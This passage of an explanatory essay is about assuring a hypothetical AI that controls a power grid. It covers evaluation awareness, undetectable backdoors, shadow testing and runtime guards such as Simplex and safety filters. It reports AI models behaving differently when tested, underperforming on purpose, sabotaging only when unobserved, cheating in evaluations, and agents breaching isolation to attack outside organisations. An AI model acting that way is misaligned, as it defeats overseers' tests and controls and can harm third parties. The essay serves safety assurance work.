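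In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. People who are good at a task seem to be better at recognising when to trust the AI. Few of the experiments resembled an emergency in a control room, but the grid AI is superhuman by definition, and when the AI was better than people at a task, adding people usually made the results worse.

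Engineers can protect the public only if they sometimes overrule the AI, but if they do so often, they lose the benefit of its superior judgement. For example, an AI might make 1,000 emergency decisions, of which one would be disastrous and 50, including that one, look wrong to the engineers. If the engineers replace all 50 with their own decisions, and 10 per cent of those are disastrous, there will be five disasters instead of one.

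Engineers could try to be more selective. With these numbers, a veto reduces disasters only if they are at least 5.4 times as likely to reject the bad decision as to reject a good one that looks odd. An engineer who rejected 80 per cent of bad decisions and 20 per cent of odd-looking good ones would still increase the number of disasters slightly, to about 1.3.

One reply is to let people veto a decision only when a checking tool finds a definite fault, such as an overloaded line. Even if the tool caught half of the bad decisions, the expected number of disasters would fall to about 0.6, provided it rejected only 1 per cent of the good ones. People would have to let the AI carry out orders that seemed wrong to them but passed every check, which may be hard to accept when the order is to disconnect a healthy region.

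A veto is also more useful when waiting does little harm. After a blackout, engineers have hours to restore power, so they can ask for another simulation or a second opinion before reconnecting a region.

Engineers could test their veto by planting bad orders in drills, much as airport security staff sometimes see images of fake weapons on their screens. If they rejected all 59 of 59 planted orders, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least 95 per cent of such orders. The drills would also have to include strange but correct orders, to show how often the engineers reject those. But the organisers can plant only orders they know to be bad, so the drills would not show how often engineers catch a bad order that looks good to everyone.

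## Systems that behave differently when tested

All the test statistics so far assume that the AI acts in a test as it would in service. According to the sixth premise, a capable system may not. Suppose the grid AI recognises 99 per cent of its 3,000 simulated emergencies as tests and never fails in those. Only about 30 tests then show how it behaves when it takes an emergency to be real, which is far too few to support its limit. If it passed those as well, the engineers would see 3,000 successes and could not tell which 30 it had taken to be real. This is another way for tests to be linked, the problem that Salako and Zhao studied.

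### Volkswagen's emissions software

Systems without AI can also behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the full emissions controls on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, says the software relied on clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. These clues closely matched the official test procedure.

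Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more passes. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. After the results raised questions, the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) uncovered Volkswagen's software, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA issued its first notice in September 2015, about six years after the first affected models.

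The researchers could compare laboratory results with road results because they could run a road test whenever they liked. Engineers could likewise compare the grid AI's behavior in tests with its behavior in routine work, but they can't arrange a real emergency.

### Recognising a test and intending to deceive

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model can have this ability without intending to deceive anyone. A learner who checks the mirrors more often during a driving test has recognised the test and changed behaviour, but probably isn't trying to fool the examiner. Volkswagen's software changed how its cars ran during emissions tests, though the software itself had no intentions. A model could behave more carefully in test-like situations simply because its training rewarded that.

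Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, point out that a model may misbehave because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. It might also deliberately underperform in a test of its abilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, distinguishes "verbalized metagaming" from "oversight gaming". Verbalized metagaming is a model's written reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it. It becomes oversight gaming only if the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result.

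### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carried out tasks with software tools.

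Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and chose the questions that worked best for each model. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. Some of this ability may come from sensitivity to writing style, because 11 per cent of the variation in one set of verdicts depended on which model had produced the transcript.

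Both studies show only that models can recognise a test when asked. Other researchers measure how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rate had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests differed, so the percentages are not comparable, but both rates rose during training.

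Developers still report the problem in 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized", so counting written remarks gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), citing an Anthropic report, describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

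### When recognition changes behaviour

Recognizing a test matters for a safety claim only if it affects what the system does. Some of the best evidence that it does comes from tests for covert actions, which a model hides from the people it works for. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions, and that removing this reasoning can increase them. A low rate of covert actions in a test may therefore be partly due to the model recognizing the test.

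In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They gave one small model 2,587 pairs of prompts, with each pair describing the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. The model refused outright in 16.5 per cent of the real cases and 10.7 per cent of the hypothetical ones. They then gave 35 models harmful requests, both unframed and with four different framings. Framing made a statistically significant difference in 21 of the 140 comparisons.

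On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the harmful requests when the prompt had no framing, 13.2 per cent when it stated that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 per cent when it stated that the situation was real. The models were at least as cautious in situations described as real as in those described as tests, contrary to what the Volkswagen case would suggest. The experiments show that describing the situation can change the models' behaviour, but not that the models were hiding their usual conduct from a grader.

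Other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who tested 25 models and found that compliance differed by more than 1 per cent in only five. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found in 2026 that awareness expressed in words has a limited effect on behaviour.

The evidence that models can recognise tests is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they behave very differently when they do. Even a small difference would matter for the grid AI, though. If it failed in 1 per cent of the emergencies it believed to be real and in none of the tests, its pfd would be up to ten times the limit. None of these studies can detect or rule out an effect of that size in a grid controller, because they tested language models on conversations, programming and other office tasks.

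### Why emergencies are the hard case

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to make its tests harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulated workplace in which a model acts as a research assistant at an AI company. They took tasks from AISI staff's real use of an AI programming tool and reran them in the simulation. Models then had to pick which of two transcripts came from a test. Most did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time.

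They had much less success with high-stakes scenarios, which gave the models an opportunity to sabotage safety research. The models could still tell these scenarios from ordinary work, often because the situation was so sensitive. Souly and colleagues distinguish recognition caused by an unrealistic environment from recognition caused by the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable, since a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it faces a dangerous situation it rarely or never meets in real work.

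A severe grid emergency is one such situation. If engineers run 3,000 simulated emergencies before the AI faces one real one, an AI with no other clues should put the chance that any given emergency is simulated at 99.97 per cent. To consider real and simulated equally probable, it would need evidence about 3,000 times as likely in a real emergency as in a simulated one. A simulated reactor accident could be even easier to recognise as a test, because many of the accidents nuclear engineers simulate have never happened at any plant.

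An AI's suspicion that it is being tested may help the engineers if it persists in service. Souly and colleagues note that if the same tasks occur in tests and in service, any suspicion the tasks cause should arise equally in both, so the tests remain representative. An AI that mistook a real emergency for a drill would then act as it had in drills. But if the drills had taught it that a blackout has no consequences, it might also take risks with the real grid.

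The worst case is an AI that can recognise both drills and real emergencies. Real measurements may contain small errors and delays that the simulator leaves out, as "Searching for rare failures in simulation" described, and the AI could use these to recognise a real emergency. Every drill could then look safe without revealing how the AI behaves in service. Comparing its behaviour in drills and real emergencies would take too long, because one grid would need 3,000 years to collect even 300 real emergencies.

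Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They acknowledge that their tests could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

### Hidden triggers that no efficient test can find

A system could also behave normally in every test but misbehave when it receives a trigger that somebody has planted. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, no efficient test can find such a trigger.

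In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor, which changes the model's answer when an application has been slightly altered in a particular way. Only someone with a secret key can work out the alteration. The idea is related to digital signatures, which anybody can check but only the holder of a key can produce. For a tester without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoor changes the answer would be about as hard as forging a signature.

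This result covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, as long as the tester can only submit inputs and look at the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for two simple types of model, even a tester who can read the whole model and its training data cannot efficiently tell whether it contains a backdoor.

The proofs depend on three conditions:

- The trainer is malicious. The proofs do not show that ordinary training creates such triggers by accident.
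- Certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.
- The tester has a realistic amount of computing time. Someone with unlimited time could find the trigger by trying every input.

The trigger must also be extremely rare among ordinary inputs, or the model would fail ordinary tests, so a storm would almost never set it off by chance. For the grid AI, the theorem is a warning about sabotage by a supplier or an intruder and has little to do with natural emergencies. It means a regulator cannot rely on testing the finished model and must also know who trained it and how.

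Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The trainer could prove that training followed an agreed procedure with honestly chosen random numbers, although this would take much more computation than training alone. Operators could add random noise to the inputs, but they would need to know roughly how large an alteration triggers the backdoor. A little further training might not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

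### Replay and shadow operation

If the AI can recognise artificial tests, engineers could instead replay real data, feeding it recorded measurements to see what it would have done. OpenAI ran a similar simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming tool. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that such results do not establish reliability in other settings. This simulation and AISI's rebuilt staff tasks show that developers can compare models on realistic everyday work, and at least AISI's tasks were hard to recognise as tests.

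Replay is less useful once the AI's decisions would affect what happens next. Suppose engineers replay the Iberian blackout from 12:19, when the second swing began, and the AI decides not to reconnect any lines. The recording shows only what happened after the operators reconnected ten of them. From that point, the engineers need a simulator, which may contain errors and signs that let the AI detect the test.

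A recording also carries traces of whoever was in control when it was made. Li and colleagues found a comparable problem when they replaced the last few messages in real conversations with new ones. Differences caused by the model that wrote the original conversation remained even after they replaced nine messages.

Shadow operation is the nearest equivalent to driving the Volkswagens on a road. The AI receives live measurements alongside the human controllers and records the orders it would give, but nobody carries them out. The readings are real, so there is no simulator to recognise. At one decision a minute, a year would provide about 526,000 decisions to compare with the AI's behaviour in simulation. If the AI disagreed with the human controllers in 2 per cent of simulated minutes and 5 per cent of similar live ones, the engineers would know that either the simulator was flawed or they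 were wrong to assume the AI behaved the same way in both settings.

None of the published tests of evaluation awareness described here was a shadow trial of a grid controller, so this benefit is still a prediction. A trial of several years would probably include no severe emergency. An AI could also notice that its orders had no effect, for instance if it ordered more output from a power station and the output stayed the same.

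### Reading and changing a model's internal signals

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test, instead of making the test more realistic. Heidari and colleagues did this with linear probes, simple formulas that detect a pattern in a model's internal numbers. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, one saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six open-weight models they studied, the best probe scored above 0.7, on the same scale as before, at separating test prompts from real ones.

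The models rarely expressed this difference in words. A model that judged their answers found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of them, and the probe's reading barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign. A regulator who relied on what the AI wrote could therefore miss a distinction that existed inside it.

A probe can be misleading. Nayan and colleagues cite work showing that some probes mostly detect a test's format, such as multiple-choice questions, rather than its purpose. To check a probe for the grid AI, engineers would need examples of real and simulated emergencies that were otherwise alike, but they have almost no real ones.

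Researchers can also change such a signal instead of only reading it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic suppressed the signals associated with evaluation awareness in the model of that name. This modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. The model may have behaved better before the change because it detected signs of a test. But the same signals may also help it recognise misuse, in which case suppressing them would make it less careful than it would be in real use.

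This kind of experiment addresses the problem more directly than counting an AI's remarks about being tested. Engineers could run the same 3,000 emergencies with the grid AI's awareness signal at its normal level, suppressed and strengthened. If failures rose from none to 30 when the signal was suppressed, the engineers would have strong reason to distrust the original clean record. If nothing changed, the result would be reassuring only to the extent that they had found the right signal. Anthropic's intervention reduced how much Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested but had little effect on its unexpressed awareness.

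### When the test itself is dangerous

A test can also cause real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

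The agents' interest in the test affected an organisation outside it. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and with monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work. It also used the incident to build a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The improvement is encouraging, but a model that recognised the new test could also get a perfect score.

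AISI sometimes gives agents access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what the agents can do. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all the institute's tests of ability. A model may appear to have solved a difficult task when it has instead exploited a weakness in the task or the test environment. A grid AI could similarly earn a clean record by exploiting an error in the simulator.

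Anyone testing the grid AI would therefore have to contain it, especially on a hardware rig or in shadow operation, where it is close to real equipment. The safest way to run a shadow trial is over a one-way connection that carries measurements from the grid to the AI. But stricter isolation may make it easier for the AI to tell that it is not in control.

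## Verifying the safeguards around the AI instead

Engineers can use testing, simulation, proof and human review to find out whether the AI is safe. The main reply to the pessimistic argument is that they may not need to know this. They could put a runtime guard between the AI and the grid, a simpler component that checks the AI's orders during operation and can block or replace them. If engineers can verify the guard by conventional means, people might have good grounds to trust the whole installation without trusting the AI.

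### Safe use of AI instead of safe AI

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two views of how to assure a system that contains AI. On the "trustworthiness" view, developers try to assure the AI itself through careful training, testing and restrictions built into the model. On the "dependability" view, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with less complex systems, at least some of which they can assure conventionally. Engineers have long treated ready-made software of uncertain origin in a similar way. Positions between these two views differ in how much the safety case relies on the AI behaving well.

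Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability view because strong safety claims need more than tests. With conventional software, the extra confidence comes from knowing how the design works and why it should contain few or no faults, but nobody has that knowledge of a trained network. They also doubt that better models will make serious failures much rarer, because such failures may come from a huge number of faults that are each very unlikely to appear. In an example they borrow from Koopman, one system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million demands, and another has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, developers would have seen practically all the faults in the first system, but only about 1 per cent of those in the second.

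Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI". They consider aligning opaque models intractable and want governments to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk uses.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard needs an accurate picture of its surroundings. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a marked area is easy to guard, because conventional navigation equipment can locate it and conventional guidance can turn it back. A self-driving car is much harder, because recognising pedestrians and other vehicles usually takes machine learning. They do not think anyone can yet assure perception based on machine learning to the level that critical systems need.

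Bloomfield and Rushby are even more doubtful about guarding general AI. Developers often build guardrails into a general-purpose model, but these share the model's perception and its picture of the situation, so they offer no protection when either is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby also think guarding artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all tasks, is infeasible. Nobody can list its hazards in advance, and it might represent the world in a way that a guard built on human concepts could not interpret. In 2025 they thought such systems were a long way off, but their argument does not depend on that forecast.

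The grid AI is an easier case, even if its developers build it on a general-purpose model. It has one job and a fixed list of orders it can give, so engineers can work out what harm each order might do. They lose this advantage if the AI can also write programs, change equipment settings or send messages, because it could then affect the grid without going through the guard.

### A capable controller with a simple fallback

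The best-known guarded design is the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable controller with a simpler one. On the grid, it would work as follows:

1. The AI runs the grid in normal conditions.
2. At short intervals, a monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the grid safe if the AI stayed in charge until the next check.
3. If it could, the AI stays in charge.
4. If it could not, the monitor hands control to the fallback, which engineers have verified for a stated range of conditions.
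5. When the grid is well within its limits again, the monitor can return control to the AI.

The monitor only has to check whether the grid could recover from the AI's order, not whether the order is wise. Nobody has to follow superhuman reasoning to run this check, which partly answers the fifth premise.

Suppose the frequency must stay above 49.8 hertz and could fall by at most 0.02 hertz per second under the worst possible orders. The monitor checks every second, and the fallback takes three seconds to stop a fall. The frequency could therefore drop for four seconds, or by 0.08 hertz, so the monitor must switch to the fallback at 49.88 hertz. A slower fallback would narrow the range of frequencies at which the AI could be in charge. If the fallback took nine seconds, the frequency could drop by 0.2 hertz, so the AI could never be in charge when the frequency was at or below its normal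 value of 50 hertz.

Aircraft designers have used a similar arrangement. The Boeing 777's flight control software has a sophisticated primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747.

Building a verified fallback for a whole grid would be difficult. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) proposes a design that does not need one. With each new order, a planner has to supply an escape plan, a sequence of commands that would bring the system back to safety. The monitor checks the plan and stores it if it passes. If the next plan fails, the monitor carries out the stored one. Neither the AI nor the planner has to be trustworthy, so engineers can concentrate on verifying the monitor. But the monitor uses a model of the grid to predict each plan's effect, and if the model is wrong, the monitor could approve a plan that would not work.

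### A filter that changes orders as little as possible

A Simplex monitor takes control away from the AI altogether. A safety filter instead replaces a dangerous order with the most similar safe one. Engineers first define a safety margin h(x), where x is the current state of the grid. The margin is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter then allows only orders that satisfy the control-barrier condition:

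dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes under the order, and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink no faster than α times what is left of it. After a time t, it is at least h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is the starting margin, so it can get very small but never reaches zero. Among the orders that meet the condition, the filter selects the one closest to the AI's, usually by minimising the squared difference between them.

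For a power line, the margin might be 100 minus the load, measured as current in per cent of the rated limit, with α set at 0.1 per minute. A line at 80 per cent has a margin of 20, so its load may rise by up to 2 percentage points a minute. If the AI orders a rise of 3 points a minute, the filter reduces it to 2, but it leaves an order for 1 point unchanged. At 95 per cent, the load may rise by at most half a point a minute, and at 100 per cent it may not rise at all.

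The guarantee fails if the margin can disappear suddenly. When a neighbouring line trips, the load on this one might jump from 80 to 110 per cent. Engineers would therefore have to base the margin on the load after the worst single fault, as the N-1 rule does. The guarantee also requires at least one permitted order in every safe state. On a crowded network, relieving one line can overload another, and the filter may have no order that keeps both within their limits.

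### Independent protection, as in a reactor

A protection system is separate from whatever controls the plant and has its own sensors, fixed limits and means of acting. In a reactor, it monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure, and if one crosses its limit, control rods stop the chain reaction, regardless of the cause. A protection system can therefore respond correctly to an event nobody has described, if the event shows up in the readings and shutting down is the right response.

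*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the protection of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware. Assessors thought no one could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so they required a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own.

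Nuclear plants often have a layer between ordinary control and shutdown, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a limitation system. It acts early to keep the plant within its limits while the plant continues to run. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, but the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns less frequent. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar arrangement for AI. One guard, which may use AI, would handle most problems, and a conventional guard would be the last defence.

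### When two channels multiply

Multiplying the pfds of two safeguards usually gives too low a pfd for the pair, because some emergencies are hard for both. Suppose one emergency in 100 is hard, and each system fails in 10 per cent of the hard ones and in none of the others. Each has a pfd of 10⁻³, so multiplying gives 10⁻⁶. But even if their failures are independent within the hard emergencies, both fail in one emergency in 10,000, a hundred times as often as that figure. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also warn against simple multiplication in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

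Littlewood and Rushby found a multiplication that does work, for a complex channel A combined with a channel B so simple that it might be perfect. Perfect here means that B never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that A fails in a randomly chosen emergency, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Then

probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

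The whole system fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, meaning that its design contains a fault. The probability of a system failure is therefore no greater than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect does not change from one emergency to the next. Given the true values of p_A and p_B, the two events are independent, so the bound is p_A × p_B. It is cautious because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does.

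For the grid, A is the AI, with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻², and B is a guard with a 10⁻¹ chance of being imperfect. Together their pfd is at most 10⁻³, which meets the limit of one AI-caused blackout in 1,000 severe emergencies. Showing that the AI has a pfd below 10⁻² takes about 300 clean tests, instead of the 3,000 needed to show 10⁻³. A 90 per cent chance that a small guard is perfect seems a reasonable aim, given an exact specification, a proof that the software meets it and a clean test record.

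The bound of 10⁻³ is an average over two possibilities. The guard has a 90 per cent chance of being perfect, in which case the installation never fails in this way, and a 10 per cent chance of being imperfect, with a pfd as high as 10⁻², which would mean a blackout every 1,000 years. The risk for an individual grid may therefore differ from the average.

The result also depends on several conditions:

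- Either channel must be able to make the installation safe without the other.
- The guard's specification must cover everything that matters for safety. A perfect guard against overloaded lines does nothing about high voltage.
- The two channels must share very little equipment.
- A fault in the guard must not make the AI more likely to fail. An AI that trained with the guard in place might learn to exploit its faults. If this raised the AI's pfd to 5 per cent whenever the guard was imperfect, the bound would be 0.1 × 0.05, or five times the limit.
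- The assessor's doubts about the two channels must be independent, or the calculation must allow for the connection. Suppose the assessor thinks there is an even chance that the developers were careful, with p_A at 0.002 and p_B at 0.02, or careless, with 0.018 and 0.18. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.1, but the average product is 0.00164, which is 64 per cent over the limit.

Littlewood and Rushby point out that two channels also create more chances for a false alarm, since either can act alone. An unnecessary shutdown costs money at a reactor, but on a grid it could cause the kind of blackout the guard was meant to prevent.

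### One cause that defeats several safeguards

A common-cause failure can disable safeguards that look separate on a diagram, just as copies of one AI can fail together in several countries. If one severe emergency in 1,000 disables both the AI and its guard, the bound doubles from 0.001 to 0.002. Improving the guard in other ways would not reduce the added 0.001.

On the grid, shared measurements are a likely cause of the AI and the guard failing together. If a faulty record shows that a disconnected line is in service, the AI might send power towards it and the guard might approve the order. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by flawed software for removing false spikes from sensor data. That software had no backup of a different design. Other parts of the control system did use different designs, but these cannot compensate for wrong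 data that reaches all of them.

Safeguards can also share a power supply or a location. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. The tsunami that followed knocked out nearly all the emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted without cooling. Having several generators did not help much because the same flood could reach them.

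Engineers can give the guard its own sensors, power supply, communication links and developers. Thapa and colleagues warn about shared suppliers, so the guard's updates and data should come from separate sources too. But separate teams can still misunderstand the same difficult situation. For example, the AI's developers and the guard's developers might both wrongly believe that solar plants stay connected at a certain voltage. Bloomfield and Rushby note that testing cannot feasibly validate full independence of failures, although modest confidence in it may be possible.

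### A grid has no harmless off state

Even a reactor can still be dangerous after it shuts down, because radioactive decay continues to produce heat that pumps or natural circulation must carry away. This heat is about 6 per cent of full power at first and about half a per cent a day later, or about 180 and 15 megawatts in a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of heat output. But shutdown stops the chain reaction, which leaves the operators with a smaller and well-understood task.

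Bloomfield and Rushby use a failed train that comes to a halt as an example of a safe failure. A grid has no equivalent, because if a guard halts it, hospitals, water pumps and traffic lights lose power. Blocking an order is not always safe either, because doing nothing may be the worst choice during a cascading failure. The two-channel result therefore does not apply directly to a guard that can only refuse orders, since such a guard cannot make the grid safe by itself.

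The best answer is a fallback that keeps running the grid, but more cautiously. It might keep large reserves, follow a fixed order for disconnecting districts, or split the network into islands that each balance their own supply and demand. Its failures would then count towards the limit. If the guard hands over control in 10 per cent of severe emergencies, the fallback has to prevent a national blackout in at least 99 per cent of those, even if the AI makes no mistakes in the rest. These may also be the hardest emergencies, because the guard hands over when the grid is close to its operating limits.

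Human operators could take over for slower problems if they stay in practice. Thapa and colleagues recommend exercises in degraded operation, which for a grid would mean regularly running it without the AI. If everything else fails, engineers need to be able to restart the grid from nothing, using stations such as hydroelectric plants that can start without an outside supply. The equipment for this must not depend on the AI. If a good restart plan cuts the average outage from ten hours to five, it halves the person-hours without power, although it doesn't make blackouts rarer.

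### Limits that block the right action

Engineers set a guard's limits for the emergencies they foresee. In a novel emergency, the AI might find the only action that would save the grid, and the guard might block it. Blocking such actions could easily outweigh the guard's benefits. If the guard did this in one of every 200 severe emergencies, and the AI never made a mistake, the installation would still lose the grid five times in 1,000 emergencies, which is five times the allowed rate.

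Guards can also affect the AI's choices even when they don't intervene. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose main system finds a manoeuvre that is safe and optimal but would probably set off the emergency brakes, so it has to choose a worse one. A grid AI with an oversensitive guard would similarly have to avoid some good responses.

As one remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operating domain into small parts, each with its own guard, and using an assured detector to select the right one. A grid might have one set of limits for calm weather, another for storms and a third for restoring power after an outage. This allows tighter limits on ordinary days and looser ones when necessary, but a novel emergency may not fit any category.

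Another remedy is to let people widen some of the limits. The guard would never allow power onto a line where a crew is working, and nobody in the control room could change that. But where the main risk is to the line itself, a control engineer could be authorised to allow 120 per cent of the rated current for fifteen minutes, after which the normal limit would return automatically. Engineers would have to prepare such options in advance, since a cascade leaves no time to discuss them. The AI might also persuade people to relax a limit that was correct.

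### Orders that are harmless one at a time

A guard that checks each order separately can miss harm that builds up across orders. Suppose ten regional guards each allow the AI to draw 100 megawatts from the same 600 megawatts of spare generation. Together, the orders would use 400 megawatts more than is available. Spanish operators reconnected ten lines before the blackout, which had a similar combined effect on voltage.

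A safety filter handles this well if its margin includes the quantity being depleted. As spare generation shrinks, the filter lowers the rate at which the AI can use it. Regional guards need a shared record of the reserve, or a central guard that checks the total. None of these safeguards would detect the loss of a quantity that nobody thought to include.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend tracking safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a supporting claim in the safety case is failing. For a self-driving car, one claim might be that it keeps at least a metre away from pedestrians. Frequent violations would be a warning even if the car had never hit anybody. Similarly, a grid operator could count how often reactive power reserves fell below their planned level.

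Reversible actions limit the damage from the combinations that remain. The AI could switch one line, wait for the voltage to settle, compare the result with its prediction and undo the change if the two differed. At 30 seconds per line, switching ten lines would take five minutes, which is acceptable when restoring supply but far too slow to stop a cascading failure. Some actions also cannot be undone quickly, such as releasing water from a dam or shutting down a power station that takes hours to restart.

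The safeguards could amplify a disturbance by reacting to one another. Thapa and colleagues warn of this for protective systems that use AI, although evidence is limited. Only 23 of the 226 sources they reviewed covered how AI-related failures spread between systems.

### Guards that depend on learned perception

If a guard uses machine learning to perceive the world, it has the same kinds of faults as the AI it checks. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking with a bicycle in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept switching her classification among vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same classifications would have had no better information.

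A simpler guard avoids this problem but protects against fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but completely ineffective against side collisions at junctions.

Grids are easier to guard than cars in this respect. Instruments measure voltage, current and frequency directly, and a conventional calculation can combine the readings into an estimate of the network's state. Learned perception matters more for things that operators cannot measure well, such as the output of rooftop solar panels. The guard could use cautious figures for such quantities. If the AI forecasts 2,000 megawatts of solar power and the guard uses a figure of only 1,200, the operator has to keep up to 800 megawatts of extra generation ready.

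Engineers could instead change the installation so the guard has less to perceive. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a driverless shuttle bus on its own track, which would not need to recognise other traffic. On the grid, more meters on local networks would let the guard measure solar output instead of estimating it. This may be a better use of money than trying to assure a more sophisticated guard.

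### Bounded authority and what it costs

Recent proposals for infrastructure combine these safeguards with restrictions on what the AI may do. In August 2026, Thapa and colleagues recommended "bounded deployment" as the default for actions that are high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible. Bounded deployment limits the AI's authority, its connections to other systems and the damage it could cause. Their suggestions include narrow permissions, human approval for some actions, ways to undo changes and a clear separation between giving advice and operating equipment. Sharma and Pursiainen's 2026 scheme also limits the AI's authority according to the situation, and puts people in command during a crisis.

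For the grid AI, bounded authority might look like this:

| Action | The AI's authority |
|---|---|
| Adjust the output of power stations | Acts alone, within a safety filter |
| Switch lines | Acts alone if the change is reversible and the guard finds no overload |
| Disconnect districts | Acts alone only within a plan that people approved beforehand |
| Restore supply after a blackout | Proposes each major step for approval |
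| Change the guard or protective equipment | None |

Thapa and colleagues also call for "runtime assurance envelopes". These would specify what an AI may observe, recommend, change or operate, which limits it must never break, how uncertain it can be before it must ask for help, and which fallback states are safe. They propose this as a research direction and do not test a working system.

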